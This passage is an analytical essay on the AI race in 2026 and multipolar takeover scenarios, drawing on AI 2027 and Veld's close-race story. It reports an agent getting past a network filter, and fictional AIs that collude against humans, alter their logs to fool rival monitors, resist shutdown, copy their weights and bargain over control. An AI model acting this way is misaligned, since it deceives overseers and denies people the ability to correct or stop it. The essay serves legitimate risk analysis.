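The original Responsible Scaling Policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make a dangerous model safe enough. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain that under version 3.0, Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards than its basic ones only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps it.

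Anthropic mainly argues that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that the government has moved towards promoting competitiveness, and that one company may be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place by itself. For example, the think tank RAND judged that the highest level of protection against theft of model weights would probably need help from the national security community.

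Anthropic also found its own danger thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high, and a longer laboratory trial was ambiguous. The committee in AI 2027 faces the same difficulty with Agent-4, because every piece of evidence against it has an innocent explanation.

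Williams and Freund at first disliked the change because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and because a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They later came to see it more favourably, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the older policy already let it relax its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. They thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise that Anthropic would not keep. The new policy also requires regular public reports on risk, including the risk from some internal models.

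The condition resembles the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leader's safety rises with its lead. The condition rarely helps in a close race. Few people would call Anthropic's lead of roughly six weeks in November 2026 clear, so the company would have to wait for its competitors to adopt stronger safeguards too. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company waited for the others, none would strengthen its safeguards, even if they all preferred stricter rules.

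Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. This could raise standards even in a close race, but only if another company adopts better safeguards first.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, although neither had a clear lead. Less than a point separated them on Epoch's index at the time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause, announced on 18 August, in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

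In the 2013 model, a leader with almost no lead takes almost no precautions, so these pauses are evidence against the model. But both companies had just learned that their own agents had attacked outside organisations, so continuing had drawbacks too. The pauses were also partial and roughly simultaneous, so neither company gave the other much chance to pull ahead. They released their next flagship models within days of each other.

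OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. Within days OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, and would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

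Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. By the end of the month it scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 53 for Astra earlier in September. OpenAI's pause can't explain that gap, because Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 before the pause began. The mid-November scores, from after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, are a better test of the pause's effect. By those scores, OpenAI was about six weeks behind Anthropic.

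The time-budget rule predicts that if OpenAI had been level with Anthropic and had then stopped completely, it would have fallen behind by the length of the stop. The pause can't have lasted much more than seven and a half weeks, from 25 September to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so OpenAI could have lost six weeks. But Anthropic was already 4.5 points ahead in early September on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, so by that measure the pause may not have set OpenAI back at all.

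Google may have gained more, since it went from more than four months behind Anthropic in early September to about ten weeks behind in mid-November. But those figures come from different indexes, and Google had probably begun work on its new models before OpenAI's pause. OpenAI remained one of the top three companies and its best public model kept improving, so the pauses delayed it by weeks at most.

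### Promises to pace the race

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September, executives and researchers at the leading companies increasingly thought they couldn't safely slow the race on their own, and wanted governments, competitors and outside institutions to restrain everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one understands the stakes.

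On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

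Evaluators inside a company could see its unreleased models and notice if it secretly kept training during a pause. This would help most with promises like Anthropic's, which depend on what competitors do. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that evaluators should be careful about what they publish, because telling companies how close their rivals are could make the race more dangerous. The paper's model gives no similar reason to avoid reporting how careful each company is.

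Neither Amodei's commitment nor Altman's limits how fast a company may go. Coordinating the pace would be harder, partly because competitors who agree to delay products could break antitrust law unless the President arranged a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. In late September Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. The accord he signed with six companies that month doesn't cover speed.

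Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat. He said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, which suggests that he thinks each company can decide for itself when to wait. A trailing company like Meta also has a commercial reason to prefer this, because it gains on the leaders if they pause alone, while a joint slowdown might preserve their lead. But Musk supported Amodei even though his company was also behind.

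China is the other obstacle in AI 2027. CBS News reported that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September summit to set up a channel for AI safety. The channel could help the two governments warn each other about an incident like the one with Agent-4, but the agreement doesn't commit either country to stop. By mid-November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger models than those they were selling when Amodei published his essay.

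## Several superhuman AIs with different makers

If the race continues and several companies stay nearly level, more than one could build an AI that outperforms people at almost everything. In *AI 2027*, only two such systems matter, one American and one Chinese, and the outcome of its "race" ending depends on how they treat each other. Other forecasters leave the number open. For example, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five core scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves and whether one actor dominates or several compete.

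### How two AIs become one

In the race ending, Agent-4 builds its successor, Agent-5, around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By early 2028 Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. Only DeepCent-2, its Chinese counterpart, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two AIs' goals differ from their makers' and from each other's, but they agree to support each other against the humans.

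Each AI then persuades its own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries put their AIs in charge of a huge arms build-up. In 2029 the AIs propose, as a way out, that both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Its goal is supposed to be the flourishing of America and China, but it serves the goals of the two AIs it replaces. In mid-2030, once its factories have nowhere else to expand, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

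Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why two AIs that don't trust each other might accept a common successor. Each side gradually replaces its own systems while the other side watches. A side that backs out when the replacement is 30 per cent complete has to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, along with everything the other side has. The plan depends on being able to give a superintelligence exactly the goals in the treaty, which nobody can do today.

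Lifland told AXRP that Consensus-1 is technically one AI but might act much as two cooperating AIs would. The merger therefore matters less than the misalignment of both leading AIs. A third AI of similar strength would have had to join their agreement or oppose it, and might have warned people. If four or five companies had been equally advanced, several AIs could have given that warning.

### A lottery instead of a war

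Gatlen thought both AIs had good reasons to cooperate but doubted that they could enforce a deal. He illustrated this with a simpler contract, a lottery that decides which AI gets deleted.

| Outcome | If they fight | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| DeepCent's AI takes control | 10% | 20% |
| Both are destroyed | 50% | 0% |

Suppose each AI values its own control at 1 and any other outcome at 0. Fighting is worth 0.4 to Agent-5 and 0.1 to DeepCent's AI, while the lottery is worth 0.8 and 0.2. The lottery doubles both AIs' chances because it always produces a winner, while a war would produce none in half of cases. Gatlen's odds match the AIs' 4-to-1 ratio of strength, but any lottery that gives Agent-5 a chance between 40 and 90 per cent would leave neither AI worse off than if they fought.

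Agent-5 is much stronger than DeepCent's AI, but Gatlen argues that it would still bargain because a weaker AI can do a lot of damage. DeepCent's AI could get China to bomb American data centres, or convince the world to shut both systems down.

If DeepCent's AI loses the lottery, it will fight, because complying means certain deletion and fighting gives it a 10 per cent chance. Agent-5 would do the same for its 40 per cent. Both can foresee this, so the lottery is no better than war unless something forces the loser to comply. Gatlen points out that no third party is strong enough to do that.

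DeepCent's AI also can't easily tell whether a smarter partner is deceiving it. Let c be the probability it assigns to Agent-5 cheating, and suppose that cheating would leave DeepCent's AI with nothing. The lottery is then worth 0.2 × (1 − c) to DeepCent's AI, which is better than war only if c is below a half. Agent-5 could offer better odds, up to 60 per cent, before it preferred to fight. At 60 per cent, DeepCent's AI would sign unless it thought cheating more than 83 per cent likely. But a very suspicious AI might demand more than Agent-5 would give.

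With a joint successor, neither AI has to accept deletion with nothing in return. But the AIs must know how to align a successor and how to combine two sets of values. Gatlen, who calls his probabilities intuitions, guessed that there was a 90 per cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them with 99 per cent accuracy. The obstacle may be smaller than it sounds, because the AIs in the scenario have roughly a year between their secret agreement and the 2029 deal, and might settle for less accuracy.

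Lifland thought AIs could be better than people at aligning their successors. He guessed that if Agent-4 worked on the problem, it would get at least a thousand times as much thinking, adjusted for quality. It might also be easier for an AI to pass on the goals it already has than for people to instil different ones. Both are reasons to think a successor's values are a smaller obstacle than Gatlen suggests, but neither helps the weaker AI check the stronger one's work.

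### Bargains among five

Five AIs could gain from peace for the same reason as two, but ten pairs would have to trust each other instead of one. Their agreement might also be unstable. If any three could overpower the other two, then however the five divided the spoils, the three with the smallest shares would hold at most 60 per cent between them and could do better by taking everything. A different three would then have the same incentive.

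This instability could help people. An AI that expects the others to exclude it has a reason to reveal the plot to its makers, especially if the makers can credibly promise it something in return. But if the AIs fail to agree and go to war with each other, people may not survive.

Lifland said "probably, but unclear" when asked whether three misaligned AIs would cooperate, because it depends on how similar their goals are. Companies that use similar training methods, or train on each other's outputs, might produce AIs with similar goals. But that would not necessarily make the AIs allies, since two AIs that each want power for themselves have opposing interests. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, made the related point that Agent-5 might take over from Agent-4 if it simply wanted power for itself.

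### Checks on one company or one AI

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American projects merge, and some of the executives and officials in charge begin to fantasise about ruling the world. A small group could secretly train the AI to obey them while it appeared to serve everyone. These executives and officials hold back partly because their allies might betray them and partly because the AI's reasoning is readable, which makes a hidden loyalty hard to disguise. Members of the Oversight Committee can also read the logs of each other's conversations with the AI.

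If the companies had stayed separate, the plotters would also have had to defeat several AIs they didn't control. Lifland said that having three companies would be much better for avoiding concentrated power.

Rival AIs could check each other too. OpenBrain uses Agents 2, 3 and 4 to monitor Agent-5, but the first two are obsolete and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. A competitor's AI might be nearly as capable as Agent-5 without being loyal to it. The slowdown ending suggests that collusion also depends on communication. When OpenBrain's researchers ask isolated copies of Agent-4 detailed questions about its research, the copies can't coordinate their answers, so their lies contradict each other.

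An AI that escaped from its company would also be in a weaker position. Lifland noted that people could switch to another company's AI and use it to look for the escaped one.

These checks require access to the other developer's AI, which competitors rarely give each other. In AI 2027, American diplomats offer in June 2028 to prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if China lets them examine its weights. China's leaders suspect a trick and refuse. American companies might refuse each other for the same reason, unless the government ordered them to cooperate.

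The AIs must also stay comparable in ability, but a small lead can become a large gap once AI does the research. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described a worst case to 80,000 Hours in which one company makes a sudden leap and uses it to find every other improvement before anyone else. Lifland expected some winner-take-all effects near superintelligence, even if the companies were close beforehand. For example, chips would be worth much more to the company with the best AI, so it might buy them from companies with worse ones. He also thought the government would probably end up trusting one company's AI.

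### Some aligned and some not

Having more companies makes it more likely that at least one succeeds at alignment, and also that at least one fails. Suppose each company independently has a 50 per cent chance of aligning its AI. With five companies, there is a 97 per cent chance of at least one aligned AI and the same chance of at least one misaligned AI. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, both chances stay at 50 per cent, as with one company.

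Lifland was very unsure how strong this correlation would be. One reason to expect a strong correlation is that techniques spread between companies, and a shared training method can fail in the same way everywhere. But companies also make different choices about safety, and a successful method could spread too.

Steven Veld, writing for the AI Futures Project, lists the advantages that aligned and misaligned AIs would each have in a contest. An aligned AI doesn't have to maintain a false story about itself, and people who recognise that it is aligned will give it compute and support. A misaligned AI can break laws, deceive people and act without permission. It can also concentrate on any field in which attack is easier than defence, while an aligned AI has to protect people in all of them.

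### Veld's close race

Veld's scenario, written with help from Lifland, Kokotajlo and others, makes two main changes to AI 2027. OpenBrain's American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. Veld also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important, but he keeps AI 2027's dates.

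The companies make different choices about safety. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph adopt a more efficient form of reasoning that people can't read, while Elaris, which values its reputation for reliability, keeps its model's reasoning readable. After NeuroMorph's AI causes the hospital deaths, the company raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4 to 9 per cent, compared with 7 per cent at Elaris and 3 per cent at OpenBrain. Elaris later uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, which has the more efficient reasoning and turns out to be mostly aligned.

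In September 2027, Agent-4, which does much of OpenBrain's security work, expects the company to discover that it is misaligned, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. DeepCent's AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned, and the two AIs merge hundreds of thousands of their copies into a single organisation in which each depends on the other. American officials in AI 2027 worry about this kind of alliance between an escaped AI and a foreign power, but it never happens there.

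The President then orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has altered its own logs and points to suspicious behaviour by Elara-3, so the results look ambiguous to human scientists. The government judges Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, which is enough for the President to order its shutdown. In the story, a check by a competitor's AI narrowly works.

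DeepCent then decides to stop running Agent-4 too, but Agent-4 copies itself to computers around the world before DeepCent finishes shutting it down. In November it publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments, warning them that America plans to dominate them. In response, America offers other countries 15 per cent of its AI compute if they let inspectors look for Agent-4 in their data centres. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin using Agent-4, which gains control of many of their weapons.

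On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China hint at a nuclear response if America keeps advancing its AI. Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI, now called Deep-2, offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone in return for most of space. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent, Agent-4 gets 25, and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25 for America and its allies. The White House agrees.

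The AIs design a Consensus-1 of their own to enforce this deal and a public treaty on AI. It needs special chips, which take most of a year to produce, so governments first shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. Humanity survives but loses three quarters of space. Deep-2 and Agent-4 also betray the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, and an American-led world government replaces them.

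The deal is generous to the misaligned AIs, which get three quarters of space even though they had shortly before put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent. If they cared only about their expected share, they should have settled for a little over a tenth. Veld says they get more because Elara-3, like the humans it represents, dislikes risk and the deaths that a war would cause. Suppose that people value a share of space at its square root. A guaranteed quarter is then worth as much to them as a 50 per cent chance of everything, so America should accept the deal only if it thinks its chance of winning a war is no better than even, or if the war would be terrible enough to make up the difference. Veld expects America would probably win, so his ending relies heavily on how terrible the war would be.

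Kokotajlo found the story's events a bit too fast and too optimistic, and thought America might have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have followed. He still took the story seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He also conceded a flaw in AI 2027's slowdown ending, in which Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down.

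Veld credits the better outcome mainly to two effects of a close race. Companies release powerful AI earlier, which alerts the public and the government, and one of the three companies, Elaris, succeeds at alignment. But he acknowledges that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. He also changed several other assumptions, so the number of companies alone can't explain the ending. His result resembles AI 2027's slowdown ending, in which an aligned American AI faces a misaligned Chinese one. Veld tried other endings, including one without Consensus-1, and ran into problems with each. He wasn't sure whether this reflected something real or his own lack of imagination, since he had borrowed Consensus-1 from AI 2027.

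### Whether defences keep pace

In July 2025, Buterin published a long reply to AI 2027, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* to add comments. Buterin's main objection was that Agent-5 and Consensus-1 gain almost godlike abilities while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though the same scenario has cures for most diseases by 2029. He argued that a world with such medicine could also clean the air in its buildings, detect new pathogens early and treat infections quickly, so a biological attack would be far from certain to succeed. He argued similarly that defenders against hacking can use AI to find and fix faults in their own software, and that people can use an AI that works for them to spot manipulation.

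Buterin concluded that the world should spread defensive technology widely, and that relying on one friendly power to win the race would be risky. He still thought slowing AI down would be useful.

Buterin's argument is weak against the last year of the race ending. By then Consensus-1 has no rival and runs most of the industry that would have to make the air filters and medicines. Humans have cures, but they get them from the AI that attacks. If several companies had comparable AIs, someone else could design and check the defences, so his objection is stronger in a close race than in the scenario he was criticising.

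More makers also mean more possible attackers. If defence is easier than attack, several AIs can protect people from one that turns hostile. If attack is much easier in even one field, such as biology, each additional misaligned AI adds to the danger, and aligned AIs may be unable to stop an attack. Lifland thought the future would probably need much stronger global governance because several superintelligences might each be able to build something that could end the world.

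### Losing control without a winner

People could also lose control even if no AI plotted against them. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a multipolar failure, a disaster that many actors cause together without any of them needing to intend it. In his story, companies adopt AI managers to keep up with competitors. Largely automated companies then trade mostly with each other, and their owners and governments gradually lose the ability to understand or stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen. Fixing any single company or AI would not prevent this, because if one company refused to take part, another would take its place.

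Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in the discussion of Critch's post that such stories still depend on misalignment. An AI that truly served a company's owners would warn them long before the oxygen ran out and help them negotiate a solution. Slightly slower growth would also put a company at only a small competitive disadvantage. If keeping people safe made a company grow 1 per cent less each year than a ruthless competitor, it would still be about 90 per cent as large as that competitor after ten years. Lifland similarly thought that even misaligned AIs would need very few resources to keep humans alive. But they could have to give up much more if people occupied land the companies wanted, as they do when Consensus-1 runs out of room.

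Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argued in January 2025 that people could lose power without any dramatic event, through what they call gradual disempowerment. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came with them, even if every AI does what its operator wants. The losses reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and governments that no longer depend on income taxes have less reason to resist those companies.

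People would still have votes and property, and aligned AIs could help them use both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these protections might also weaken once the institutions that enforce them stop needing human cooperation. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many give their citizens little say in government, although Norway shows that this isn't inevitable.

Lifland described the same pressure between the two countries in AI 2027. If one country doesn't put its AIs in charge of a rapid industrial build-up, he argued, the other will do so and "wreck that country". Having more companies would create this pressure within each country too, but having one leading company wouldn't remove it as long as there was a foreign rival.

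Filan raised a more hopeful argument from Guive Assadi, an earlier guest on his podcast. Assadi expects many AIs with different goals, which would trade with each other and need something like property rights. If humans were part of the same system, the AIs would have a reason to respect human property, because an AI that took the belongings of obsolete humans would set a precedent for better AIs to do the same to it.

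Lifland objected that intelligence has limits. The best possible AIs would have no successors to fear, so they could take everything. If the generation before them foresaw this, it would gain nothing by holding back. Filan replied that AIs might take ages to reach those limits.

A handful of superintelligent AIs may also be too few for such a system. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo in 2025, warned that these few AIs would effectively control everything, including the robot armies and the information people see. Lifland suspected that, especially in a fast takeoff, there would be a moment when a few people, companies or governments could settle the future, and that their choice would matter more than how many AIs existed afterwards. A slower takeoff, which he also considered plausible, would give many AIs and their owners more time to establish rules before anyone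 had that power.
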